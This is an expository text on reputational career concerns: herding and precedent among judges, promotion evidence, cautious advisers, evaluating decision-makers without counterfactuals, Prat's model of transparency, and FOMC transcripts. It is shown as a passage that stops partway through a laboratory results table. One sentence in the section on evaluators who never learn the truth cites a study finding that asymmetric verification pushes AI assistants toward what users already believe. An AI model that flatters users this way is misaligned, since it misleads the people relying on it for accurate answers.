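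Six courts can agree and still be wrong if later courts follow earlier ones. Suppose they consider the same question in turn, with two equally likely answers, and each court's signal is right 70 per cent of the time. A court that is evenly torn follows its own signal. If the first two courts agree, the third should join them even if its own signal favours the other answer, because two signals outweigh one. Its ruling then gives the fourth court no new information, so the fourth court faces the same choice. All six agree whenever the first two do, and in those cases they are wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If all six had followed their own signals and still agreed, they would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

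An error of this kind can last. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of herding models, explains that herds usually break easily when new information arrives. Here, that information would have to come from the Supreme Court, which seldom reviews a question on which the lower courts agree. The survey also reports the legal scholar Eric Talley's objection that courts will rarely herd in this way because judges publish their reasons. A later court can learn from an opinion what evidence the earlier court had, and whether it had any of its own.

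The two models disagree about how judges behave because they assume different motives. Each of Daughety and Reinganum's courts makes the best use of its information for the case in front of it, so it does not distort its decision by the definition used for Levy's judge. But later courts would have learned more if it had followed its own signal. Levy's judge gives too much weight to her own signal, which makes a herd easier to break but also makes her contradictions weaker evidence. With *q* = 0.8, a contradiction by a judge who uses the efficient cutoff of 0.74 lowers the probability that the record is right to 37 per cent. A contradiction by a careerist judge lowers it only to 52 per cent, so a later court that knew her motives should still lean slightly towards the record.

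### What the records of promotion show

Levy's model predicts that judges are most likely to win promotion if they contradict earlier decisions and the higher court upholds their rulings, and least likely if they follow earlier decisions and the higher court reverses their rulings. It also predicts that where career concerns are stronger, losing parties will appeal a larger share of the rulings that contradict earlier decisions, and the higher court will reverse more of those rulings.

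A proper test of the model would need data on whether each ruling departed from earlier decisions and how it fared on appeal. The studies of promotion described here have data on appeals but no measure of departures from precedent, so they can test only part of the model.

Salzberger and Fenn (1999), in *Judicial Independence*, studied 64 judges of the English Court of Appeal between 1951 and 1986. They collected 461 judgments in cases against ministers or government departments, and asked what predicted promotion to the House of Lords, then the highest court. Levy reports that judges were more likely to be promoted if the Lords reversed them less often, and that ruling against the government did not reduce their chances. The reversal rates are rough. They ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, which suggests that some are based on very few cases.

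A second English study looked at promotions one level down. *Pandering Judges* (Blanes i Vidal and Leaver, 2008) followed 275 High Court judges between 1985 and 2005, when senior judges largely decided who would join the Court of Appeal. Critics accused the senior judges of favouring people like themselves, and 40 per cent of judges from elite schools and chambers won promotion, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Most of this gap disappeared once the study allowed for characteristics such as experience, legal specialism and record on appeal. In June 2003 the government announced a plan to take these decisions away from the judges. While the details were still open, the senior judges began to favour candidates from outside the elite and candidates with no personal ties to them. The evaluators seem to have had a reputation of their own to protect, a motive that Levy's model leaves out.

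Politics played some part in judges' promotions in England too. Hanretty (2015), in *The appointment of judges by ministers*, found that between 1880 and 2005 judges were more likely to be promoted if the party in power had also appointed them to their previous post.

It plays a much larger part in the United States. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2015), in *The Role of Competence in Promotions from the Lower Federal Courts*, found that presidents take little account of competence when promoting judges. Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, used far more data, covering 2,588 federal district judges since 1930, of whom 232 rose to a court of appeals. They estimated how each characteristic changed a judge's odds of promotion in a given year.

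| Characteristic | Change in the odds of promotion |
|---|---|
| The president belongs to the party that appointed her | about 8 times as high |
| Publishes more opinions a year* | 43% higher |
| Influential cases cite her opinions more* | 26% higher |
| Appeals courts reverse her more often* | 15% lower |

\* For a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average judge and one at the 84th percentile.

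Davidson and colleagues suggest that judges from the wrong party have almost no chance of promotion, and that merit helps to decide among the rest. The effect of reversals is modest, and when Davidson and colleagues restricted their data to 2001–2012, the years Choi and colleagues had examined, they could not detect it either. They attribute the difference to the larger number of promotions in the full data.

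The penalty for reversals is in the direction that Levy's model predicts, but any account in which reversals reveal mistakes would predict the same. The penalty might even reflect bad luck, since some appeal panels are harsher than others. Courts assign the panels at random, so Davidson and colleagues could check whether judges who drew harsh ones lost promotions as a result. They found no sign of this, but the test was weak because it covered only 116 promotions and panel harshness did not predict reversal rates very well.

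### Whether there is a right answer, and whether ability wins promotion

Levy's model needs a fact for the higher court to discover. In *Appealing Judgments* (2000), Daughety and Reinganum describe appeals courts as having wide discretion over what the law means, so a reversal shows only that a higher court reads it differently. Levy argues that her results hold even when people disagree about the correct decision, as long as everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The model can also let *w* stand for whatever the higher court would decide, as *Stampede to Judgment* does. But ability then means skill at predicting the higher court, and a ruling that Levy counts as a mistake may be a sound reading of the law that the higher court rejects. This weakens the case for discouraging judges from contradicting earlier decisions, even though their behaviour is the same.

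The other assumption, that evaluators reward ability, looks doubtful for the United States. Promotion is also unlikely there. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, put the share of district judges who are ever promoted at 11 per cent. And not every judge is thinking about promotion or politics. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* presents evidence that federal judges, who have life tenure and fixed salaries, want to follow the law as well as advance their policy preferences.

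When American judges do have a realistic chance of promotion, some seem to respond to what the president wants. Davidson and colleagues cite a study by Ryan Black and Ryan Owens of appeals judges who were plausible candidates for the Supreme Court. While a seat was vacant, these judges ruled for the federal government and in line with the president's views more often. Judges with no such prospects did not change. This is a career-concern distortion, but the judges are trying to show that they agree with the evaluator. Levy argues that her results hold as long as the wish to show the right ideology is weak. If it is strong, she notes, rulings may stop depending on the judge's private information at all.

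English promotions fit the assumption about ability better, since a judge's record on appeal appears to have counted for more and party for less. They fit less well with Levy's assumption that the evaluator is an outsider who learns the right answer only through an appeal, because the senior judges who chose among English candidates could read a judgment and decide for themselves whether it was right.

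## When the decision determines whether the evaluator learns who was right

Levy also solves her model for an evaluator who, like the senior English judges, can read a judgment and tell whether it was right without waiting for an appeal. In her Proposition 4, judges behave worse under this evaluator, even though they cannot hide a mistake from him. They contradict earlier decisions more often when he always learns the right answer than when he learns it only from appeals, even if learning it takes him no effort.

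When Levy was writing, a British commission had proposed that a panel drawn mostly from outside the legal profession should select judges. She concludes that judges may rule better under such a panel than under senior judges, because the panel knows less.

### Why following the record shelters a weak judge

The senior judges' checking is uniform, meaning they are equally likely to learn the right answer whichever way the judge ruled. Appeals make checking selective, because most appeals are against contradictions.

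In one example, the record has strength *q* = 0.8, and a judge exactly at the appeals-only cutoff has an ability of 0.57 and a signal against the record. If she follows the record and nobody appeals, the evaluator assigns her the average ability of everyone who follows, 0.747. Followers are right 91 per cent of the time, but she knows her chance of being right is only 75 per cent, because her signal points the other way. If the evaluator were going to learn the truth, she could therefore expect a reputation of only 0.728. If she contradicts the record, her expected reputation is 0.757 without a check and 0.736 with one. A check thus lowers her expected reputation by about 0.02 whichever way she rules.

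Losing parties appeal 52 per cent of contradictions and 9 per cent of other rulings, so the judge suffers this loss much more often if she contradicts. The difference exactly offsets the better reputation that contradicting would otherwise bring, so she is indifferent between contradicting and following. When the evaluator always learns the truth, the judge suffers the loss either way, so she and some slightly weaker judges prefer to contradict.

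Levy gives no numbers for this comparison. The cutoffs in this table are a new calculation from her formulas.

| Strength of past decisions *q* | Efficient cutoff without appeals | Careerist cutoff, truth learned only from appeals | Careerist cutoff, truth always learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.521 | 0.518 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.569 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.612 | 0.606 |

The distortion is large, and the evaluator's information barely changes it. In 1,000 cases with *q* = 0.8, giving the evaluator full information raises the number of rulings that contradict the record from 283 to 290 and lowers the number of correct rulings from 787 to 783. Judges who cared only about the outcome, and whose rulings were final, would contradict the record in 104 cases and get 840 right.

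Levy predicts that when a judge contradicts the record and the loser appeals, the higher court will reverse her more often if senior judges control promotion. With *q* = 0.8, the reversal rate is 52.9 per cent under that system and 52.3 per cent under the other, so a study would need more than 100,000 such appeals under each to detect the difference reliably.

Levy's welfare comparison also assumes that appeals are costly enough, and it leaves out how well each system sorts able judges from weaker ones. In her model, sorting is much better when the evaluator always learns the truth. With *q* = 0.8, a single ruling then explains about 7 per cent of the variation in ability, compared with about 2 per cent if he relies on appeals. The lay panel gets four more correct rulings in 1,000, but it learns less than a third of what it could have learned about the judges.

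### If the evaluator never learns the truth

Suppose there are no appeals and the evaluator never finds out who was right. Every judge who contradicts then gets the same reputation, whatever her ability and whatever she learned from the case. If contradicting brought a better reputation than following, every judge would contradict, and if it brought a worse one, none would. Decisions can therefore depend on private information only if the two reputations are equal, which makes every judge indifferent between the two rulings.

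With *q* = 0.8, the reputations are equal if judges use a cutoff of about 0.559. No judge would lose anything by ignoring this cutoff, but random checks would give judges a reason to keep to one. If both kinds of ruling were equally likely to be checked, the cutoff would lie between 0.559 and 0.562, however frequent the checks were.

It matters more which rulings the evaluator checks. The cutoff would rise to 0.583 if he learned the truth about every contradiction and no other ruling, and fall to 0.539 if he learned it only about rulings that followed the record. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a similar asymmetry pushes AI assistants towards what their users already believe. For Levy's judges, though, even the most favourable pattern of checking leaves the cutoff far below 0.8.

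### Why binding precedent backfires

If appeals against contradictions restrain weaker judges, a higher court might try to encourage more appeals. Levy models binding precedent as a higher court that favours precedent so strongly that it sometimes reverses a judge who was right to contradict it. Losing parties then have a better chance of winning an appeal, so they appeal more contradictions. Yet judges contradict precedent more often than they would without binding precedent (Proposition 5).

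The reason is that a reversal no longer proves the judge wrong. With *q* = 0.8, about 48 of every 100 contradictions are right and 52 are wrong. Suppose the higher court begins to reverse half of the right ones and all of the wrong ones. If judges did not change their behaviour, the share of contradictions that go to appeal would rise from 52 to 76 per cent, and nearly a third of the reversed judges would have been right. A reversed judge's reputation would rise from 0.71 to 0.74, so weaker judges would have less to fear. If the court reversed every contradiction, a reversal would reveal nothing about the judge, and the cutoff would fall from 0.569 to 0.557.

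Binding precedent also does direct harm in the model, because the higher court decides some cases wrongly and the parties spend more on appeals. But Levy's judge cares only about her reputation, and a judge who felt obliged to obey precedent would presumably follow it more often.

Extra appeals do help if the higher court still reverses only mistakes. Levy gives the example of a plaintiff who wants to be known for fighting every case. If past decisions favour him, he will appeal more of the rulings that contradict them, and weaker judges will be more reluctant to make such rulings.

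### Advisers with a safe option

A judge's mistaken ruling can come to light whichever way the judge decided, but many advisers have an option that never reveals whether they were right. If an investment officer turns down an acquisition, for instance, nobody finds out whether it would have paid off.

In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) study an adviser who receives a private signal about a project and either recommends it or turns it down. The organisation carries out every project she recommends. She has a small stake in the results, so without career concerns she would recommend exactly the projects the organisation wants. Unlike Levy's judge, she does not know her own ability.

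In their numerical example, half of all projects are good, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses. An adviser should therefore recommend any project that is more likely than not to succeed. Half of all advisers are able, and an adviser's reputation is the probability that she is one of them. Turning a project down leaves her reputation at 0.50. If advisers followed this rule, a success would raise it to 0.56 and a failure would lower it to 0.40.

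Recommended projects would succeed 62.5 per cent of the time, and at that rate the adviser's gains and losses in reputation cancel out. But if she recommends a project with a 50 per cent chance of success, her expected reputation is 0.48, so she does better to turn it down. In equilibrium she recommends a project only if its chance of success is at least 52.5 per cent, and she turns down one in ten of the projects she should recommend.

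Selective checking alone does not explain this caution, because Levy's judge contradicts the record too often even when the evaluator checks every contradiction and nothing else. It also matters whether the decision-maker knows her own ability. Levy's weaker judges know they are weak and follow the record, so following it is a sign of low ability. In the model of Lukyanov and colleagues, able and less able advisers turn down projects equally often, so the evaluator learns nothing about ability from a rejection. Lukyanov and colleagues cite 2015 work by Chen in which advisers who know their own ability can take too many risks instead.

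### Whether senior advisers are more cautious

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, ask how caution changes with status. Their adviser compares what she would gain in career value from a success with what she would lose from a failure. She may also receive a bonus for a success. She recommends the risky option if her confidence that it will succeed is above

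cutoff = loss / (gain + bonus + loss)

With the gain of 0.06 and the loss of 0.10 from the last example, a bonus worth 0.04 puts the cutoff at 0.5. Without a bonus the formula gives 0.625, but this is not an equilibrium, because if advisers used that cutoff, a failure would hurt their reputations more and each would want still more confidence before recommending a risk. An adviser who cared only about her reputation, and whose payoff was proportional to it, would end up never recommending a risk.

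Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the cutoff rises with reputation if the loss from a failure grows fast enough relative to the gain from a success. Senior advisers then recommend fewer risks than junior ones, but a larger share of those risks succeed. They assume this condition and give a case in which it fails.

It can also fail because a well-established reputation barely changes. Suppose able advisers' recommendations succeed 70 per cent of the time and other advisers' 50 per cent, and the bonus is again worth 0.04. An adviser with a reputation of 0.5 would want to be 50 per cent confident before recommending, while one with a reputation of 0.9 would want to be only 46 per cent confident. The second adviser would lose less reputation from a failure, so the bonus matters more to her.

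Organisations can also make income depend less on reputation. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) points to tenure and severance pay as ways to do this, which can lead to more efficient behaviour. Stricter approval, by contrast, does not change which risks the adviser recommends in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model. If a committee blocks half of her risky recommendations regardless of merit, her reputation does not change when one is blocked. The organisation then takes half as many risks and gets half as much evidence about her.

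### Paying for failure

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that it is cheaper to correct an adviser's excessive caution by paying her when a project she recommended fails than by paying her a bonus when it succeeds.

Either payment has to persuade the adviser whose project is only just worth recommending. In their example, the organisation's best cutoff is a 50.8 per cent chance of success. A project at that cutoff succeeds about as often as it fails, so the two payments would have to be almost equal, at 0.027 for a success or 0.028 for a failure. But recommended projects succeed 63 per cent of the time, and most of the success bonuses would go to advisers confident enough to recommend their projects without one. Failures are rarer and concentrated among the doubtful projects, so paying for failure costs 39 per cent less.

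Instead of paying cash, the organisation could promise not to dismiss the adviser or reduce her responsibilities after a failure, provided that she can rely on the promise. If it can protect her only up to a limit, it should protect her up to that limit and then add a success bonus. The saving also depends on her basic salary being fixed. If the organisation could cut her salary to offset the payments, the two schemes might cost the same in total.

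A large enough payment for failure would bring in bad projects, but the best payment does not even remove all the excess caution. At the ideal cutoff of 50 per cent, the least promising projects only break even, so the organisation loses almost nothing by missing a few of them, while the smaller payment saves it money on every failure. It therefore aims for a cutoff of 50.8 per cent, between the ideal and the 52.5 per cent that advisers would choose without the payment.

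An organisation can also change what outsiders learn. Suppose an internal reviewer catches some bad projects before they start. If outsiders see the veto, they draw the same conclusion about the adviser as they would from a failure, so she has the same reputational reason for caution. If the veto is confidential, outsiders cannot tell it from a decision to turn the project down, so her reputation is at less risk. Confidential review therefore reduces the payment she needs by more than open review does.

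In the example, this advantage holds only over a small range. Once the confidential reviewer catches about 5 per cent of bad projects, the adviser needs no further encouragement, and a stricter review would make her too bold. With open review, she reaches that point at about 7 per cent.

### When other people decide what the evaluator learns

In the examples so far, the organisation carries out a recommended project in a fixed way, but often the result depends on how hard someone else works on it. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models a client who needs an expert's certification before starting a project. The project succeeds only if it is good and the client puts in enough effort.

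If the client makes little effort, people can blame a failure on poor execution. Suppose an able expert's assessments are right 90 per cent of the time and a less able one's 60 per cent, and the expert's reputation, meaning the probability that they are able, starts at 0.5. If the client's effort gives a good project a 50 per cent chance of success, a failure lowers the expert's reputation to 0.44. If greater effort raises that chance to 90 per cent, a failure lowers the reputation to 0.29. A success raises the expert's reputation to 0.6 in both cases.

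Making it easier for clients to exert effort can therefore stop the expert from certifying anything, even though every project would now be worth more. The client gets nothing, and nobody learns more about the expert. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen, but they don't argue that it usually does. The result requires an expert who dislikes uncertainty about future income. If her career value were proportional to her reputation, the possible gains and losses would cancel out, and she would certify every project a client was willing to take on.

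More thorough work can also hide whether advice was right. In *Reputation without a Control Group*, Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026) study an adviser who warns that a task will be unusually difficult. If the worker uses the standard method, the project fails exactly when the warning was right. If he heeds the warning and uses a more thorough, more expensive method, the project succeeds either way, so only an occasional outside review gives any evidence about whether the warning was right.

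Workers in this model learn the standard method by watching their predecessors use it. After a failure confirms the adviser's warning and improves her reputation, she can therefore avoid a test by withholding the next project. The next worker then never sees the method in use, finds it costly to reconstruct, and chooses the expensive method instead. Lashkery and Lukyanov use a constructed numerical example, which shows that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is. The outside reviews eventually end a less able adviser's protection, though this can take a long time.

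### Telling which of two people knows more

An evaluator may have two people to compare, as when voters compare what the government did with what the opposition proposed. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether this comparison would let voters work out which side knows more.

In the model, a government and an opposition each care only about being judged the better informed. One of them has all of the other's information and some of its own, but the voters do not know which. In each of many periods, the voters see the government's choice, its result and the opposition's proposal. If the two sides disagree, the voters never see how the opposition's proposal would have turned out. Babichenko concentrates on scoring tests, in which voters score each period based on what they saw and pick the winner by the average score.

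A scoring test can identify the better-informed side if both sides commit to their proposals at the same time. With two options, the government's score is the value of the result if the opposition proposed the same option, and minus that value if it proposed the other. The government therefore tries to match the opposition, while the opposition tries to differ. To avoid losing on average, the government has to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on each option's value. If the opposition knows more about those values, the government will sometimes get the probabilities wrong, and the opposition can take advantage.

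This test achieves good sorting at the expense of discipline, because it leads the government to make bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. The government can choose the better option only 10 per cent of the time, because if the opposition expected it to do so more often, the opposition would gain by proposing the other. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of the welfare the government could have achieved. A coin toss would guarantee half.

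In politics the opposition usually responds after it has seen what the government chose. No scoring test can then reliably identify the better-informed side. Babichenko gives a simple example of the difficulty, which also applies to more complicated tests as long as they lead the government to make the best decisions it can. A safe option always pays 2, and a risky one is equally likely to pay 1 or 3. The government has a signal about the risky option that is right three times in four, and takes the risk when the signal is good. There are two possibilities:

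- The opposition knows nothing of its own.
- The opposition sees the government's signal and, whenever that signal is bad, also learns exactly what the risky option would pay.

In the second case the opposition knows more, but only about the periods in which the government plays safe, when nobody sees how the risky option would have turned out. An ignorant opposition can recommend the risky option at random in a quarter of those periods, and the voters will see the same pattern of choices, proposals and results as they would with an informed one.

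If one option is safe and the opposition has to speak first, a scoring test works. The voters count only the periods in which the government takes the risk, and mark the opposition down when its advice turns out worse than the alternative. The test works because an ignorant government cannot pick out the periods in which a well-informed opposition is wrong. If both options are risky, no scoring test works, whichever side speaks first.

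These negative results depend on voters seeing only choices and outcomes. Babichenko suggests asking both sides to forecast the outcome of whatever the government chooses. Voters can then compare each forecast with what happened, and over many periods the better-informed side will have the smaller average squared error. Voters could also let the two sides take turns in government and compare the outcomes.

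## Showing the evaluator the decision as well as its result

The voters in Babichenko's model see everything the government does. An investor in a fund usually learns what return the manager earned, but little about the trades that produced it. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that if the investor can see her trades too, he may judge her less accurately and earn less, even if the extra information is free and no competitor can exploit it.

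Outcome transparency means that the evaluator sees how a decision turned out, and action transparency means that he sees the decision itself. In Prat's model, outcome transparency helps the evaluator, but action transparency can hurt him, because a manager who knows that he will see her decisions may ignore what she has learned and do what people expect of an able manager. Action transparency can worsen both her decisions and the evaluator's judgement of her ability, whereas in Holmström's model an employer who knows more about a worker's ability gets less effort from her but can judge her better.

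### A manager who recognises only good shares

Prat's example is abstract, but it fits a fund manager who studies a share and then buys it (*d* = *y*) or avoids it (*d* = *n*). Half the shares are good (*w* = *y*) and half are bad (*w* = *n*), so *q* = 0.5. Half the managers are able. An able manager always recognises a good share, but her signal about a bad share is no better than a coin toss. A less able manager's signal is no better than a coin toss for any share.

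Unlike Levy's judge, the manager does not know her own ability. She cares only about her reputation, which here is the probability that the investor gives to her being able. Among 800 managers who each study one share, the signals come out like this:

| | Signal *y* | Signal *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Good share, able manager | 200 | 0 |
| Good share, less able manager | 100 | 100 |
| Bad share, able manager | 100 | 100 |
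| Bad share, less able manager | 100 | 100 |

If they all follow their signals, 500 of the 800 are right, or 5/8.

Suppose first that the investor learns only whether the manager was right. Of the 500 managers who were right, 300 are able, so being right gives a manager a reputation of 0.60. Of the 300 who were wrong, 100 are able, so being wrong gives her 0.33. (Prat prints 0.40 for the second figure, but the argument works with either.) The manager therefore wants to be right as often as possible. Her signal is right 60 per cent of the time when it favours buying and 67 per cent when it favours avoiding, so she follows it.

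Now suppose that the investor also sees what she did. He can then work out whether the share was good, and if he expects managers to follow their signals, Bayes' rule gives these reputations:

| | Share was good | Share was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bought it | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager avoided it | 0 | 1/2 |

If the share turns out to be bad, both decisions look the same. If it turns out to be good, buying looks much better, because no able manager would have missed it. So buying never looks worse. A manager whose signal is *n* buys the share even though she believes it is twice as likely to be bad as good, because she can expect a reputation of 0.56 from buying it and only 0.33 from avoiding it.

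Following the signal is therefore not an equilibrium, and Prat proves that following it only part of the time is not one either. The only remaining possibility is pooling, where every manager makes the same choice regardless of her signal. If all managers buy, for example, each is right half the time, no more often than if she had done no research.

### When honest decisions survive

In this example, able managers are better than others only at recognising good shares. A manager with a signal of *y* therefore has a 60 per cent chance of being able, and one with a signal of *n* only a 33 per cent chance, so nobody wants to admit to an *n*. If able managers were also better at spotting bad shares, admitting to an *n* would do less harm to a manager's reputation.

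Prat works out exactly how much better they have to be. Let *A*(*y*) be the difference between an able manager's chance of a correct signal and a less able manager's when the share is good, and *A*(*n*) the same difference when it is bad. Let *S*(*y*) and *S*(*n*) be the proportions of all managers who get the signal *y* when the share is good and when it is bad. Provided that the signal is worth following in the first place, an informative equilibrium exists if and only if

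[*q*/(1 − *q*)] × *S*(*n*)/*S*(*y*) ≤ *A*(*n*)/*A*(*y*) ≤ [*q*/(1 − *q*)] × [1 − *S*(*n*)]/[1 − *S*(*y*)]

The ratio in the middle measures how much ability matters for recognising bad shares compared with good ones. Managers hide an *n* when the ratio is below the lower limit and a *y* when it is above the upper limit.

In the example, ability makes no difference with bad shares, so the ratio is 0. The lower limit is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, so the condition fails. If able managers instead mistake a bad share for a good one only a quarter of the time, the ratio rises to 0.25/0.5 and the lower limit falls to 0.375/0.75. Both equal 0.5, so the condition just holds. Honest decisions therefore survive only if able managers' error rate on bad shares is at most 1/4.

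A stronger prior makes the condition harder to meet. If 60 per cent of shares are good instead of half, the highest error rate that still allows honest decisions falls from 25 to 17 per cent, because a manager who avoids a share is now more likely to have missed a good one.

Meeting the condition makes honest decisions possible but does not guarantee them, because a pooling equilibrium always exists as well.

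### Why the evaluator wants to look but should promise not to

The next table extends the example to other error rates, on the assumption that managers settle on the best equilibrium available. Its last two columns show how much of the variation in managers' ability the investor can explain after one decision.

| Able managers' error rate on bad shares | Correct decisions, result visible | Correct decisions, both visible | Ability explained, result visible | Ability explained, both visible |
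|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 50% | 7% | 0% |
| 30% | 67.5% | 50% | 14% | 0% |
| 25% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 25% | 26% |

In the bottom two rows the condition holds, so letting the investor see the decision does not change what managers do, and the investor learns a little more about them. In the top two rows the condition fails and managers pool. Pooling harms discipline and sorting, because managers ignore their research and the able ones are right no more often than the rest.

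Yet the investor would always like to look at the trades once they have been made. If managers in the first row follow their signals because they believe their trades are secret, looking lets him explain 17 per cent of the variation in ability instead of 7. In the last row, looking adds only about one percentage point. He is therefore most tempted to look where managers would do the most harm if they expected him to. Prat concludes that whenever the condition fails, the evaluator should commit in advance not to see the decision. He will want to break this commitment later, as with Frankel and Kartik's promise to put less weight on gamed data, so an outside rule that keeps trades secret may serve him better than his own promise not to look.

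### Why it matters how often outcomes come to light

So far the investor has always learned whether the manager was right. But evaluators often see a decision long before its results. Prat's example is a health reform, whose provisions the public can read at once but whose effects take years to appear.

The only thing that deters a manager from hiding an unflattering signal is the risk of being wrong. If nobody ever learns the outcome, she can take the flattering decision and lose nothing. If the outcome does come to light, she will probably turn out to have been wrong. Prat proves that for any given chance of seeing the outcome, there is a highest chance of seeing the decision at which managers still follow their signals, and that this limit never falls as outcomes become easier to see. His formula gives these limits for two versions of the example:

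| Chance that the investor sees the outcome | Highest safe chance of seeing the decision, error rate 50% | Highest safe chance of seeing the decision, error rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 50% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 3% | 49% |

So even in the original example, the investor can look at some trades at random, as long as he looks at fewer than three in ten and always learns the results. With an error rate of 10 per cent, he can look at every trade if he learns the outcome at least 22 per cent of the time. But Levy's judges, who know their own ability, rule slightly worse when the evaluator always learns the truth.

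Prat concludes that organisations should not reveal a decision, or the intention to take one, before people can see its consequences. Many governments already had similar rules when he was writing. More than 30 countries had open-government codes, and all of them allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, released working papers and internal recommendations only once the government had put the decision into effect.

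A decision can take effect before its results are known, though, and with a health reform the gap could be years. Delay is not always enough either. In the original example, managers ignore their signals even if the investor is certain to learn every outcome, so he would have to keep most trades secret permanently.

Prat also cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues, which found that American pension funds had earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds, even though pension funds are overseen by professionals at the sponsoring company. These professionals ask managers to explain their strategy, while the thousands of small investors in a mutual fund mostly look at returns. The finding fits the model, but pension funds and mutual funds differ in other ways that could also explain it.

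### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. All of them speak at its meetings, though only 12 can vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed no other record was kept once the minutes were done. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members discovered that staff had kept transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later did the same for new ones.

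Economists can therefore compare what members said when they thought their remarks were private with what they said once they expected publication. The formal votes were public throughout, but they concealed much disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded who spoke against the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. According to her corrected figures, voting members objected 11.8 per cent of the time and non-voting members 19.3 per cent. Only 7.5 per cent of official votes were dissents.

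Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Votes, which were already public, were not affected, as we would expect if publication was the cause. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. Meade and Stasavage add that the discussions came to include more prepared statements and fewer of the interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks that had been common before.

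In a larger study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before 1993, governors disagreed with the chair 29 per cent of the time. After the change, their rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points, and the rate for regional presidents fell by about 4.

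Some of the disagreement may have moved into private conversations, since members could still speak to the chairman before a meeting. This would have been easiest for the governors, who work in the same buildings as he does.

### Did newcomers change more than veterans?

A comparison of the years before and after 1993 also picks up anything else that changed around then. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing members with one another. If career concerns influenced members, publication should have affected newcomers most, because outsiders knew least about their ability. The researchers followed the 19 members serving in October 1993 for four years before and after that date, and used software to sort the members' remarks into topics.

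At each meeting, members first discussed the economy, which they had prepared for, and then discussed policy, where they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal. The table shows how much more a member changed after 1993 than a colleague with 20 more years' experience at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
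| Statements made | −6%* | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3%* | −52% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In the policy discussion, newcomers spoke up less often, asked far fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics. Hansen and colleagues also used each member's choice of topics to estimate how likely that member was to go along with Greenspan. This likelihood rose by 3.5 per cent for newcomers compared with veterans. The direct record of who had disagreed showed a change in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Private talks with the chairman are unlikely to explain the results, because the results were stronger among regional presidents alone, who had fewer chances for such talks.

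More encouragingly, when discussing the economy, newcomers cited more figures, spent more of their remarks on data and raised topics that differed more from their colleagues'. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that newcomers had prepared more thoroughly between meetings, as Holmström's model would predict. Newcomers' choice of topics also began to have more influence on what other members, particularly Greenspan, talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

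The evidence on preparation has weaknesses. A member who expects outsiders to read the transcript might quote figures just to look well prepared. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, the estimate for numbers cited in the discussion of the economy was about the same size, although it was not statistically significant. Influence over topics also does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

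Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of publication on the recommendations themselves. They built a model of the committee in which members differ in their information, in how much they care about reputation, and in whether they lean towards high or low rates. According to their estimates, when members expected publication, they made the right recommendation more often in recessions, less often in booms, and more often overall. The overall improvement came mainly from members hiding their leanings to look competent and unbiased. Regional presidents, who tend to favour higher rates than governors, moved towards recommending lower rates, and governors moved towards higher ones.

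Prat's model cannot capture this benefit, because his experts differ only in ability. But nobody has an independent record of which recommendations were right, so Iaryczower and colleagues had to infer this from economic forecasts and the recommendations themselves. Their conclusion therefore depends on how accurate their model is.

### Committees in the laboratory

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) reports an experiment with 132 students in Zurich. In each round, two students formed a committee and a third acted as the evaluator. The committee had to say whether a jar was blue or red. Both colours were equally likely, and the experimenters knew the right answer. A quarter of committee members were well informed and received a ball of the jar's colour. The others drew a ball from the jar, and its colour matched the jar's 55 per cent of the time. Unlike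 Prat's experts, members knew whether they were well informed.

The two members first told each other which colour they favoured, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red only if both voted for it, so blue was the status quo. The evaluator then learned the right answer and estimated how likely each member was to be well informed. Each member earned more the higher this estimate was, and gained nothing from a correct decision in itself.

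| What the evaluator saw | Wrong decisions, all rounds | Jar was blue | Jar was red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the committee's decision | 27.0% | 28.3% | 25.8% |
| Decision and individual votes | 30.8% | 15.5% | 46.1% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 33.3% | 15.8% | 50.7% |

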